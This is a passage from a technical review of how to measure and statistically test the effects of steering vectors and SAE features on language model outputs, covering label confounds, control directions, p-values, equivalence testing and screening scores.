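The score for the old letters was higher than the score for the meanings in all five new arrangements, but the two scores overlap. In the fifth row A still means "taboo", so a push away from the letter A is also a push away from that meaning. The last three rows, in which two labels trade places, make it possible to roughly separate the push towards letters from the push towards meanings. Suppose steering raises one letter and lowers another by the same amount, and does so equally for each of the three pairs of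 labels that Gao and colleagues tested. A pure push towards letters then adds nothing to the average meaning score in these rows, because its effect on that score is fully reversed for one pair and halved for the other two. Likewise, a pure push towards meanings adds nothing to the letter score.

The three rows average 3.63 for letters and 0.92 for meanings. Adding the two effects gives 4.55, close to the 4.63 measured under the original labels, so this simple split fits well. By this estimate, about 80% of the original effect followed the letters. Someone who tested only the original labels would have attributed all of it to the meanings.

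The result varies by model and dataset. In a larger test that also changed the order of the options and replaced the letters with X, Y, Z or 1, 2, 3, Qwen2.5-7B followed meanings more (2.20 against 1.55), while Llama, Mistral and Gemma followed the old labels. Qwen was also the exception on questions about logical entailment. Shih and colleagues tested function vectors and found a pattern more like that of the other three models. When they reassigned the output labels, the unsteered models followed the new labels, but the steering effect did not reverse.

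Gao and colleagues found that the part of the vector along directions affecting the letters' logits had only 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of the letter effect. Removing this part left almost no effect on letters but did not strengthen the effect on meanings, so it was not masking a strong concept vector. It is better to prevent the problem by pairing each letter with each answer equally often during construction, so that the letters cancel in the average. The test is still worth running, because balancing did not fully remove the problem for Tan and colleagues.

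Word labels can cause the same confusion as letters. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026), the models judged whether one statement contradicts or follows from another. On the contradiction items, they were right when they answered "contradiction" and wrong when they answered "entailment". A vector from right answers to wrong ones was therefore almost the same as a vector from "contradiction" to "entailment". The paper's remedies include balancing the right and wrong examples within each class.

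A vector may also favour whichever answer is already more probable. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a vector built to favour correct answers in Gemma-3-4B. It favoured whichever answer, correct or wrong, was more probable before steering. A vector that only made the model more confident would do the same. If steering multiplies every logit by 1.2, the gap between the two answers' logits grows by 20%, whichever is ahead. Reassigning letters may not reveal this, because the same answer can stay ahead under the new letters. The experimenter should also report the shift separately for questions where the target answer starts ahead and questions where it starts behind.

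The same idea works for behaviours if the two explanations predict different results on some prompt. A vector against sycophancy might make a model more accurate or simply make it disagree with people. Luo and colleagues therefore tested 64 facts twice, once with a user who had the fact wrong and once with a user who had it right. They used two models and two scoring methods, and in all four combinations steering improved the score when the user was wrong, which is the result most papers would report. In three of the four, steering also lowered the score when the user was right, which fits a vector that makes the model disagree with the user.

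### Many vectors can pass

Suppose the Paris vector beats every control in the table. It still may not be the only vector that would. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that outputs can't identify a unique steering vector. For small pushes, the change in the logits is about αJv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activations. If some other vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then

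J(v + v₀) = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect on the output, even if they point in very different directions.

This argument is weakest in assuming that such a v₀ exists. A model has far more logits than dimensions in its residual stream, so J could in principle give every direction an effect. J also changes from prompt to prompt, and v₀ would have to satisfy the equation on all of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that 86% to 94% of dimensions are inert, but they base this on how much activations vary along each direction, not on how much each direction affects the logits. They acknowledge that they haven't verified the link between the two.

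In their experiments, interventions with nearly the same effect on generated text had clearly different effects on next-token logits. They steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B towards five traits, such as formality, and then added random vectors perpendicular to the steering vector. Classifiers that scored the generated text found little difference, about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. But adding a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector moved the next-token logits 0.54 to 1.05 times as far as the steering vector itself had.

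They also compared each steering vector with one from a principal component analysis. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet the text scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. They take this as evidence that very different vectors are equivalent, but the scores could also be close because neither vector changed the measured sentiment much.

The conclusion is easier to defend for a score built from a fixed set of tokens, which uses much less information than the full set of logits. For a small push on one prompt, the contrast shift is about α(g · v), where g is the gradient of that score. Adding to v any vector at right angles to g leaves the shift unchanged. Sixty prompts give at most 60 independent gradients, so in a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions there are, to a first approximation, at least 4,036 independent directions that could be added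 to v without changing any of the 60 shifts. Using more prompts, more word lists and the controls described above reduces that number, but it stays in the thousands.

Experiments with larger pushes gave similar results. In the sycophancy test by Luo and colleagues, control vectors with a cosine of about 0.30 to the CAA vector produced 73% of its effect on average. Gao and colleagues averaged the gradients of the letter scores and scaled the result to the length of the CAA vector. The resulting vector moved the old letters almost twice as far as the CAA vector did, even though the cosine between the two was only 0.33.

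If the vector passes every control, this supports the claim that adding it raises the probability of "Paris" more than the tested alternatives do. It doesn't show that the vector is the model's own representation of Paris, because many other vectors could have produced the same shifts.

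## Deciding when a shift counts as an effect

A contrast shift is a continuous score, so even with good controls, the experimenter has to choose a cut-off before saying that a feature steers or that 18 of 24 concepts are steerable. Because the cut-off turns the score back into a yes or a no, a badly chosen one brings back the faults of flip counts.

Suppose 100 features have contrast shifts that are normally distributed around 0.9 nats with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a feature passes if its shift is at least 1 nat. About 31% pass. If a small change to the experiment adds 0.2 nats to every shift, the pass rate rises to 69%. With a cut-off of 2 nats, the pass rate would be zero both before and after the change. How much the pass rate changes depends on how many features lie near the cut-off, just as a flip rate depends on how many answers are near-ties.

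Pass rates and mean shifts can also rank models differently. In the audit by Wu and colleagues, Gemma-2-27B had a mean contrast shift of 22.9 nats and 54% of its concepts passed, while Qwen2.5-72B had a mean shift of 7.1 nats and 88% passed. They sensibly treat the mean shift as the main result.

### Four kinds of rule

Suppose a Paris vector produces a mean contrast shift of 0.4 nats over 60 prompts, with a standard deviation of 1.2 across prompts. The standard error is 1.2/√60, or 0.155, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.7. Random vectors of the same length produce mean shifts centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, so 95% of them fall below 0.82. Four common rules lead to different conclusions about whether the Paris vector's shift counts as an effect.

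| Rule | Verdict | Error it controls |
|---|---|---|
| The shift is at least 0.5 nats | Fail | None at a fixed rate; it screens out small measured shifts |
| The shift exceeds 95% of the random directions' shifts | Fail | Passing a vector that is no better than a random one |
| The 95% confidence interval excludes zero | Pass | Claiming an average shift when the true average is zero |
| All three tests pass | Fail | Making the combined claim when any part of it is false |

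A fixed threshold in nats is easy to compare between studies, but its false alarm rate depends on the noise in the measured average. If a vector's true average shift is zero, its measured average would almost never reach 0.5 nats with 60 prompts, but would do so about 15% of the time with six.

The confidence interval accounts for that noise, but an interval that excludes zero is poor evidence, by itself, that the concept matters. Nearly every vector, including a random one, changes the average at least slightly, so with enough prompts the interval will exclude zero for nearly all of them. In the example, about 42% of random directions move the contrast further, up or down, than the Paris vector does.

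Comparing the shift with a percentile of the null distribution (the spread of shifts from control interventions) fixes this, but only for the controls used. A vector that shifts the score more than random directions do may still shift it less than a Tokyo vector does. A tiny shift can also pass if the controls hardly move the score.

Statisticians call the last rule an intersection–union test. If each component test has a false alarm rate of at most 5%, so does the whole rule, because a false combined claim has at least one false part, and that part passes its test at most 5% of the time. The rule therefore needs no correction for multiple tests.

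Requiring a shift to pass several tests makes it easier to miss a real effect. If four independent tests each detect a real effect 80% of the time, all four will detect it only 41% of the time. Luo and colleagues required their sycophancy vector to pass six tests, which compared both the average effect and the low end of the effects with three kinds of control. They stress that failing this requirement doesn't show there is no effect, and they report each test separately so that readers can see which one failed.

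### How many random directions a test needs

Suppose an experimenter compares a concept vector with N random directions, and b of them produce a shift at least as large. If the concept vector were just another random direction, it would be equally likely to rank anywhere from first to last among all N + 1. The p-value is the chance of ranking at least as high as it did:

p = (b + 1)/(N + 1)

Even a vector that beats every control can't get a p-value below 1/(N + 1).

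| Random directions | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.048 |
| 99 | 0.010 |
| 479 | 0.0021 |

Using b/N as the p-value is a common mistake, because it gives zero when no control does better. In *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, Phipson and Smyth (2010) show that if researchers test 30,000 genes with 1,000 random permutations each, about 30 genes will get a p-value of zero even if no gene has any effect. No correction for multiple tests can remove them, because zero multiplied by 30,000 is still zero. Adding 1 to both b and N amounts to including the original result among the random ones, as *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) explains.

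The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. For 24 concepts the threshold becomes 0.05/24, or 0.00208, so N + 1 must be at least 480. With the minimum of 479 directions, each concept vector would have to beat all of them to pass. With 1,999 directions, a concept vector could pass even if three of them beat it.

The concepts can share the same random directions. One forward pass gives the probability of every token in the vocabulary, so a single random push shows how far "Paris", "piano" and "freedom" each move. If all the steering vectors have the same length and are added at the same layer, testing 479 random directions on six prompts takes 2,874 runs for all 24 concepts. Words with several tokens need more runs. Sharing directions makes the tests depend on one another, but the Bonferroni correction doesn't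 assume independence.

A test can easily have too few control directions for any vector to pass. Luo and colleagues began with a threshold of 0.01 and 100 directions for each of three kinds of control, but the smallest p-value they could get after correction was 3/101, or 0.03. They calculated that they needed at least 299 directions of each kind and used 320. Four of the shuffled-label vectors then had a larger average effect than the real one, giving a p-value of 5/321, or 0.016. This failed at 0.01 but would have passed at 0.05, so it matters that they had fixed the threshold in advance.

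Wu and colleagues used only five random directions. If concept vectors were no different from random ones and only had to beat all five, about four of the 24 concepts would pass by chance. Their rule has two further requirements, and at least 71% of concepts passed it in each of the smaller Qwen3 models, so chance is unlikely to explain the results for the group as a whole. But outranking five random directions is not enough to show that any particular concept steers.

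Under the stronger assumption that random shifts follow a normal distribution, even a few directions can give a small p-value. If five random shifts have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3, for example, a concept shift of 1.5 has a p-value of about 0.005. But five values are too few to show whether the distribution has long tails. Raj used 20 directions per control and cautiously called a result beyond the 97.5th percentile descriptive evidence rather than a significance test.

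The right correction depends on the claim. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, distinguishes the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of any false positive, from the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. Bonferroni controls the family-wise error rate, which suits a claim that singles out one concept, such as "Paris is steerable." Researchers who claim that "most of these concepts are steerable" can tolerate a few false positives and control the false discovery rate instead. They usually do this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which compares the k-th smallest of 24 p-values with 0.05k/24. If 12 concepts beat every control, 39 random directions as controls are enough for all 12 to pass.

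### What to resample

A confidence interval describes how much a result would vary if the experimenter repeated the study with a new sample. The bootstrap estimates this variation by drawing from the existing sample with replacement, recalculating the result, and repeating thousands of times. The interval supports different claims depending on what the experimenter resamples.

| Claim | What to resample |
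|---|---|
| This vector favours Paris on prompts of this kind | Prompts |
| Vectors built this way steer concepts in general | Concepts |
| This vector does more than an arbitrary one | Control directions |
| Larger models are easier to steer | Models |

Testing a claim about a method for building vectors may also require resampling the examples used to build them. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found that vectors built from 5 to 30 examples varied widely. With 200 to 500 examples, vectors built from repeated samples had cosine similarities above 0.99, so resampling barely changed their direction.

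Collecting more of the wrong thing hardly helps. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, show this for comparisons of training methods, where more test items reduce the noise in each score but only more training runs reduce the variation between runs. Concepts and prompts have a similar relationship. With C concepts and P separate prompts for each, the variance of the overall mean is roughly

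σ_c²/C + σ_p²/(CP)

where σ_c is the standard deviation between concepts and σ_p the standard deviation between prompts for the same concept. Suppose these are 8 and 4 nats, with 24 concepts and six prompts each. The standard error is 1.67. Doubling the prompts lowers it only to 1.65, while doubling the concepts lowers it to 1.18. Concepts do vary a lot in practice: in Qwen3-8B, Wu and colleagues found average shifts of 20.4 nats for objects and 7.5 for abstract ideas.

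Many studies use the same few prompts for every concept. The formula then leaves out any effect those prompts have on all concepts at once, and an interval computed by resampling concepts applies only to those prompts. Knopov and Shvai make the same point about methods that share a test set.

Wu and colleagues' results show how much the choice can matter. They report two intervals for the trend with model size in the same five models, one from −0.11 to +0.73 and the other from −2.87 to +4.05. They attribute the wider interval to using three prompts per concept instead of six. But halving the number of prompts should widen an interval by a factor of 1.4 at most, and this one is eight times as wide, so something else must have changed. The wider interval is close to what the scatter between the five models alone would produce, and it is the safer one to use when judging whether model size matters.

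Results that share a prompt aren't independent. Raj scored the same open-ended prompts in four models, and resampled each prompt together with its results from all four. Treating the results as separate observations would probably have made the confidence interval too narrow.

Whatever the unit, the comparison should be paired by subtracting the unsteered score from the steered score on the same prompt before averaging. The log-probability of "Paris" might have a standard deviation of 3 nats across prompts, both with and without steering, while the shift has a standard deviation of only 0.5 nats. With 60 prompts, the paired standard error is 0.06 nats. If the steered and unsteered runs used different prompts, it would be 0.55 nats, and matching the paired precision would take 72 times as many prompts. Comparisons between a concept vector and a control vector should be paired for the same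 reason.

### Real shifts that are too small to matter

The main objection to continuous measures is that a trivial change can count as an effect. If steering raises a token's probability from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶, its log-probability rises by 4.6 nats, about three times the shift in the toy case, but the model will still write the token only about one time in a million. If the shift is also the same on every prompt and larger than any random direction produces, it passes all four rules. Using log-odds gives the same 4.6 nats, and collecting more data only makes the result look more certain.

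Luo and colleagues report a less extreme case, in which they tested their method on 1,024 new factual claims. In Qwen3-14B, steering raised the logit of the right answer relative to the wrong one by an average of 0.37, with a 99% lower bound of 0.32, but did not significantly improve accuracy. This is unsurprising, because a shift of 0.37 changes an answer only if the two options were already that close. Researchers can use statistics to show that the shift is real, but they still have to judge whether a shift of that size matters.

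The best reply to the objection is to decide before the test what size of shift is the smallest that would matter. Statisticians call this the smallest effect size of interest. The lower end of the confidence interval then has to be above this value, not just above zero. If the value is 1 nat, a shift of 1.5 nats passes with an interval from 1.1 to 1.9 but not with one from 0.4 to 2.6.

The one-in-a-million token can still pass a minimum set in nats, so the experimenter should also report the absolute probability before and after steering. Whether that probability needs its own minimum depends on the claim. An experimenter who wants to control a model could require the concept tokens to reach a total probability of at least 0.01, which would take a rise of 13.8 nats from 10⁻⁸. This minimum shouldn't be used to test whether a feature affects the output at all, because, like flip counts, it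 would reject real effects on tokens that start far behind. For that claim, a rise of 4.6 nats may be important if control tokens with similar starting probabilities didn't rise as well.

There is no standard threshold, in nats, for counting a shift as an effect. One reasonable way to choose one is to measure how much an ordinary change to the prompt shifts the log-probabilities of the same tokens. If adding "I have just come back from France" raises the contrast between "Paris" and "Tokyo" by 2 nats, a vector that raises it by 0.1 is weak by comparison, even if its p-value is very small. The choice is still a judgement, but stating it in advance lets readers disagree with it.

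### Prompts that move the wrong way

The average shift can also satisfy every rule when steering has the opposite of its intended effect on many prompts. In 2024, Tan and colleagues found negative slopes for almost half the questions in several of their 40 datasets, and they called these cases anti-steerable.

Braun and colleagues use a simpler definition based on a single steering strength. If Δm is the change in the logit difference between the matching answer and the other answer, the anti-steerable fraction is

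P(Δm < 0)

In tests on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 datasets about personality and behaviour, steering shifted the model in the wrong direction on about a third of all questions, and the fraction ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets. Braun's thesis also reports that rewriting the prompts used to build the vectors didn't solve the problem. Across seven kinds of prompt, the overall fraction stayed between 29% and 43%. Even in the six most steerable datasets, where the average change was 2.1 to 3.2 logits, the fraction was between 9.5% and 22.5%.

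Even with these fractions, the average change can be highly statistically significant. If the changes are normally distributed and a third are negative, their mean is 0.43 standard deviations above zero. With 500 questions, as in Braun's tests, that mean is nearly ten standard errors from zero. Readers given only the average and its p-value could not tell that steering had failed on one question in three.

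The fraction needs a baseline, because a useless vector would move about half the questions each way. A value near 50%, as in Braun's six least steerable datasets, therefore suggests that the vector has no consistent effect. Reporting the same fraction for random directions would show what to expect from vectors that weren't chosen to represent the concept.

Anti-steerability is not a fixed property of a question, because a question that moves the wrong way under one vector may move the right way under another. Braun compared vectors for the same behaviour built from different kinds of prompt. Their average effects agreed well across datasets, with many correlations above 0.8, but agreement across individual questions was much weaker, and some pairs of vectors had a negative correlation.

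The definition also treats a change of −0.01 the same as a change of −3. A better report would use the smallest effect of interest to divide prompts into those that moved the right way by at least that much, those that moved the wrong way by at least that much, and those that moved less. This would also clear up confusion about the term "anti-steerable". *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) uses it for about a quarter of its prompts, whose logit differences didn't shift meaningfully at ordinary strengths. Much stronger steering almost always shifted them, but produced incoherent or off-topic text.

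Some of this failure is predictable. Braun found fewer anti-steerable questions when the activation differences for individual examples pointed in nearly the same direction as their average. Bhattarai and Alhanai measured the same kind of agreement in six newer models and found that it correlated with the steerability slope at 0.63 to 0.82. They didn't report anti-steerable fractions, so their results support only a link between this agreement and the average effect of steering.

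A decision rule can take into account the questions on which steering works worst. Luo and colleagues took the seventh-lowest effect among 128 questions, roughly the fifth percentile, and required it to be higher than the same statistic for the control vectors. The sycophancy vector raised the score by 4.23 on average, but its seventh-lowest effect was −1.5, and it failed this test against all three kinds of control.

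This is a useful protection for anyone who plans to use a vector, but it can put strong vectors at a disadvantage. A control that barely moves any answer has a seventh-lowest effect close to zero, well above −1.5. Luo and colleagues also say they don't know how often the test would detect a vector that should pass. When the question is whether a vector has an effect, it is better to report the fraction of answers that moved the wrong way than to reject the vector because of it.

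### Claiming that there is no effect

A shift that fails to reach significance doesn't show that the feature doesn't steer, because a small or noisy experiment misses most real effects. To claim that there is no effect, the experimenter needs to show that the test could have detected one large enough to matter.

A quick way to check whether a study is large enough is to calculate its minimum detectable effect, the true shift that it would find significant 80% of the time. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates this as 2.8 times the standard error. In the example with 60 prompts and a standard error of 0.155, it is 0.43 nats. If the smallest effect of interest is 0.2 nats, that study is too small for a null result to be strong evidence against an effect of that size.

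In Raj's tests of side effects, steering lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, by an average of 10 percentage points over 56 conditions. The interval included zero in 42 of those conditions, but each condition had only 64 questions. If steering changed whether the answer was right on a fifth of the questions, the standard error would be 5.6 points and the minimum detectable effect about 16. Those 42 results are therefore weak evidence that the model kept its maths ability, and Raj doesn't claim that it did.

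In equivalence testing, the burden of proof falls on the claim that the shift is negligible. The experimenter chooses a margin δ before the study and takes as the null hypothesis that the true shift is at least δ in either direction. Rejecting it requires two one-sided tests, one showing that the shift is above −δ and the other that it is below +δ. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and +δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test has its own 5% error rate.

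Suppose steering with a feature shifts the contrast by 0.05 nats, again with a standard error of 0.155. The 90% interval runs from about −0.2 to +0.3. This lies within a margin of 0.5 nats either side of zero, so an experimenter who chose that margin can call the average effect negligible. If the margin were 0.2, the result would be inconclusive, because the interval includes both zero and shifts large enough to matter. The experimenter would need about 310 prompts to have an 80% chance of confirming equivalence within 0.2 nats, even if the true shift were exactly zero.

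Knopov and Shvai found that a small study can have little chance of confirming that two methods are equivalent. An earlier comparison of two training methods had used two runs of each. The methods' scores differed by less than 0.006, which was within the equivalence margin of 0.01, but the equivalence test gave a p-value of 0.33. Because scores varied so much between runs, a study of this size had only about a 3% chance of confirming equivalence. It would have needed 12 runs of each method for an 80% chance, even if the methods were identical.

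The margin has to be chosen before the interval is known. One can always compute the smallest margin that contains the interval afterwards, but that margin only shows which effects the data rule out. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* calls such values exclusion bounds, and treats one result with a bound of ±0.427 as inconclusive because a defensible margin would have been smaller.

When only one direction matters, a one-sided test is enough. Under Raj's limit on damage, for example, a steering strength counts as safe only if the lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy stays within the allowed loss. A noisy benchmark therefore makes it harder to call steering harmless.

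A feature can pass an equivalence test on the average shift and still have large effects on individual prompts. If it raises the contrast by 2 nats on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 nats on the other half, the average is zero, and with enough prompts it will pass any equivalence test. Reporting the average absolute shift alongside the mean reveals these effects, since it would be 2 nats here. The absolute shift has to be compared with that of random directions, because absolute values can't cancel and even a useless vector will have an average above zero.

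A null result also applies only to the layers and strengths that the experimenter tried. Luo and colleagues also recommend inserting directions of known similarity to the target vector before drawing any negative conclusion, to find out how similar a direction must be for the test to detect it. If the test misses even close copies of a vector that works, its failure to detect a new feature provides very little information about that feature.

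## Whether a probability shift predicts what the model writes

Nearly every measure so far uses a single next-token distribution or scores text that the model didn't write. People who steer a model usually care about the text it goes on to write, and a reliable shift at one token doesn't guarantee that this text will change. The evidence linking probability shifts to changes in the written text is good when both measurements count the same tokens, and gets weaker as the text measure depends less on those tokens.

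### Screening features with one forward pass

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, so generating text with each one takes a lot of compute. Arad and colleagues designed a one-step score to pick out the features worth trying. They take a feature's top 20 logit-lens tokens, give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience,", and compare the next-token distributions with and without steering. They steer strongly, increasing the feature's activation by 10 times the largest activation of any feature on the prompt.

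In each distribution, they find whichever of the 20 tokens ranks highest and compute

P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

where p is that token's probability, r is its rank, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the difference between the two runs:

S_out = P(steered) − P(unsteered)

The rank makes almost no difference to high scores. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, and a token with a probability of at least 0.1 must be in the top ten, so its rank weight is above 0.9999. The unsteered term should also be tiny on a neutral prompt, and dropping it avoids a forward pass. So in practice, the output score is the highest probability that any of the feature's 20 tokens reaches under strong steering.

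This makes it a raw probability score, so like other such scores it mostly misses changes in the probability of rare tokens. This is reasonable for predicting text, because a token with a probability of 10⁻⁵ will almost never appear, but it would be a serious fault in a test of whether the feature has any effect. The "hair" feature scored 0.81 and the "primary" feature scored 0.000005.

To check the score against generated text, Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They steered the model with each feature as it continued 50 prompts by up to 20 tokens. They measured generation success, the average number of times the feature's top 20 tokens appear in a continuation. They chose each feature's steering strength by weighing generation success against perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under a language model. To keep the text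 coherent, they also excluded strengths that produced more than three of the top 20 tokens per continuation.

Without filtering, generation success averaged about 0.5 to 0.6. An output-score cut-off of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features and raised the average by around 0.4. A cut-off of 0.9 raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4. Removing the same number of features at random did not significantly improve it. Some of the gain comes from layer depth, because high scores are concentrated in later layers, and features from those layers averaged about 0.8 before filtering. But filtering by score also helped within the later layers, where the strictest cut-off again gave an average of 1.1 to 1.4.

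This is good evidence that a shift at one token predicts how often the same tokens appear in the next 20. It is weaker evidence that the shift predicts whether the model writes about the feature's concept, because both measures use the feature's own logit-lens tokens. One feature in Gemma-2-2B has "contact" as its top token and "lenses" further down the list. Its output score was 0.215, well above the 0.01 cut-off, but steering with it made the model write about "the lenses of the lenses of the lenses". The generation success measure counts every "lenses" in that text as a success.

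AxBench is a more independent test because a judge model grades the text. The maximum score is 2. Arad and colleagues ran it on 1,000 concept-feature pairs from two layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B.

| Features kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| At least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| At least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
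| At least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The paper's headline two- to threefold improvement comes from comparing the last row with the SAE scores that AxBench originally reported, 0.191 and 0.140. The new unfiltered run already beat those scores, perhaps because it used different instructions or the judge is unstable. Compared with that run, filtering improved the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

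Each concept comes with one feature, so filtering out a feature also removes its concept. The filtered averages therefore cover only the remaining concepts, while AxBench's scores for other methods cover the full set. Those scores include 0.630 at layer 20 for ReFT-r1, a weakly supervised method, and 1.075 for prompting the model. The output score is useful for choosing features, but these numbers don't show that SAE steering performs as well as the alternatives.

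### A screening score without a concept

The output score needs a list of tokens for each feature. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tried a score that needs none. They start from token confidence, the negative average log-probability of the k most probable tokens:

C_k = −(1/k) Σ_j ln p_j

They then subtracted its unsteered value from its steered value to get ΔC_k. They set k = 1, so ΔC_k is the fall in the log-probability of the top token, which can be a different token in each run. A negative value means that the model became more confident. They used almost the same neutral prompt ("From my experience,") and the same steering factor of 10, and looked for features with large changes in either direction.

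They trained 90 SAEs on three models and graded text for 100 concepts per SAE with AxBench's method.

| Model | No selection | Output score | Change in token confidence | Gain over output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 | 41% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 | 37% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 | 13% |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score. The gains calculated from the means in their table are smaller, so the 52.52% may be an average of the percentage gains for individual SAEs.

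The comparison also favours their own score. For each SAE, they tried several subsets of features, some with only one feature, and kept the subset that steered best. They then used the output score to select a subset of the same size. As with operating points, picking the best of several inflates the result. If nine subsets had the same true score and independent errors of 0.1, the best measured score would be about 0.15 too high, which is more than the gap between the two methods in any of the three models. The real subsets overlap, so the bias is probably smaller.

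Even if the two scores are about equally good, the result affects how we should interpret concept-specific scores. The judge's concept comes from a description of the text that activates the feature. The output score uses the tokens that the feature's direction promotes, which may not match that concept, and token confidence doesn't use any particular tokens. Both scores probably work mainly by removing features that barely affect the output. Many measures could do that, so success at screening is poor evidence that a score measures the concept.

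Token confidence can't replace a concept-specific score for other purposes. In the toy case, suppose steering adds 3.5 to Paris's logit. Paris's probability rises from 0.02 to 0.40, and London's falls from 0.40 to 0.24. The top answer changes from London to Paris, and Paris's log-probability rises by 3.0 nats, but token confidence barely changes because the top probability is still about 0.40. Even when token confidence does change, a push towards Tokyo can change it by the same amount as a push towards Paris.

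Readable feature labels aren't a good substitute for either test. Across the 90 SAEs, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.30 between how well descriptions of an SAE's features predicted their activation and how well the SAE steered.

### Predicting the shift before steering

In April 2026, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* tried to forecast the effect of steering without doing any steering. It applies the logit lens to the hidden states at each layer and records how often the right answer comes out on top:

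A(ℓ) = share of prompts whose top logit-lens token at layer ℓ is the correct answer

The experiment used 25 pairs of opposing answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "hot" and "cold", with similar prompts for each pair. The steering vector was the difference between the mean activations for the two answers. The outcome measured was the largest rise in the target answer's probability at any layer. In five models, with 23 or 24 usable pairs each, the highest value of A had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with that rise.

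Much of this correlation comes from pairs for which both numbers are close to zero. Without the pairs whose highest A was 0.1 or less, the correlation fell to 0.50 in Pythia-2.8B (only nine pairs left) and 0.52 in Gemma-2-2B (only twelve). In the other three models it stayed between 0.84 and 0.93. So the predictor is good at identifying single-word concepts that this method won't steer, but its ranking of the rest is less dependable in some models. For "even" and "odd", A reached 0.27 in Gemma-2-2B, yet steering raised the target's probability by less than 0.01. The logit lens ranked "odd" below 13,000th for that steering vector, so the vector hardly pointed towards the word.

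The method usually selects late layers. For the five tasks studied in most detail in Gemma-2-2B, A was zero in the first 16 of 26 layers, even though a trained classifier could predict the answers from every layer with more than 93% accuracy. Late layers make sense for a single word because the vector has a short path to the logits, but they may be a worse choice for behaviours. When Raj searched for the best layers for sycophancy, refusal and five other behaviours, the chosen layers were 35% to 52% of the way through three of the models and 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5.

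Both the predictor and the outcome concern one token, so the high correlation doesn't test whether a probability shift predicts the text a model generates. The paper includes a few examples of generated text. Steering from London to Paris at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Steering at layer 13 didn't change the text. A similar vector made OLMo-2-1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, place the British government in "Paris, and the French government is based in Paris". These examples show that generated text can follow the token shift, but there are too few to show how often it does.

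### From one token to a whole reply

An older proposal extends the measurement from one token to a complete answer. It uses the paired GPT-4 replies that Pres and colleagues scored in 2024, one matching a behaviour and one opposing it. A reply's log-probability shift is the sum of its tokens' shifts. Their pipeline works as follows:

1. Measure the likelihood of both replies to each prompt, with and without steering.
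2. Rescale the likelihoods in each run, using the average of the most likely opposing reply and the least likely matching reply.
3. Sort the replies by their likelihood without steering, and keep the cases where the model's preference for the behaviour is weakest. These are the least likely matching replies and the most likely opposing ones.
4. Average the changes for the two groups separately, on the hardest 25%, 50% and 75% of cases.

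The first score is positive if steering promotes matching replies, and the second is positive if it suppresses opposing ones. Because of the rescaling, neither is in nats. Pres and colleagues tested CAA and inference-time intervention (ITI), which adds a truthfulness direction to selected attention heads. The results for the hardest 25% were:

| Intervention | Promoting the behaviour | Suppressing the opposite |
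|---|---|---|
| ITI towards truthfulness | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| CAA away from hallucination | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| CAA towards corrigibility | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| CAA towards short-sightedness | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| CAA towards hallucination | 0.01 | 0.02 |

They also tested whether a sycophancy vector affected truthfulness and found almost no effect. They concluded that CAA steered less well than multiple-choice tests had suggested. The experiments used few prompts and one small model, Llama 2 7B Chat, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little and the results are now mainly of historical interest, though the separate scores are worth keeping.

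The row for short-sightedness shows why. Both kinds of reply became less likely, but the short-sighted ones fell by less than the farsighted ones, so adding the two scores gives a contrast of +0.03, which looks like a small success. This can happen when steering makes one important word more likely and all the others slightly less likely. Suppose it adds 3 nats to one token of a 50-token reply and takes 0.1 nats from each of the other 49. The reply's log-probability falls by 1.9. An opposing reply of the same length that loses 0.1 nats on every token falls by 5.0, so the contrast is +3.1 even though both replies became less likely.

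A fall in the probability of these replies doesn't prove that the model would write fewer short-sighted answers. The probability may have moved to short-sighted answers with different wording, and in the earlier example from the same paper, "immediate" became at least a hundred times as probable. The pipeline also measures each token's probability given GPT-4's previous words, not the steered model's own, so it can't detect whether the steered model would go off topic or repeat itself.

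### Text that did not follow the answers

Raj also ran the four models at the frozen operating points, which had been chosen with two-option questions, on 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the answers from 0 to 4 without being told which model or steering condition had produced them. The last two columns split the changes in the same way as the test in both directions.

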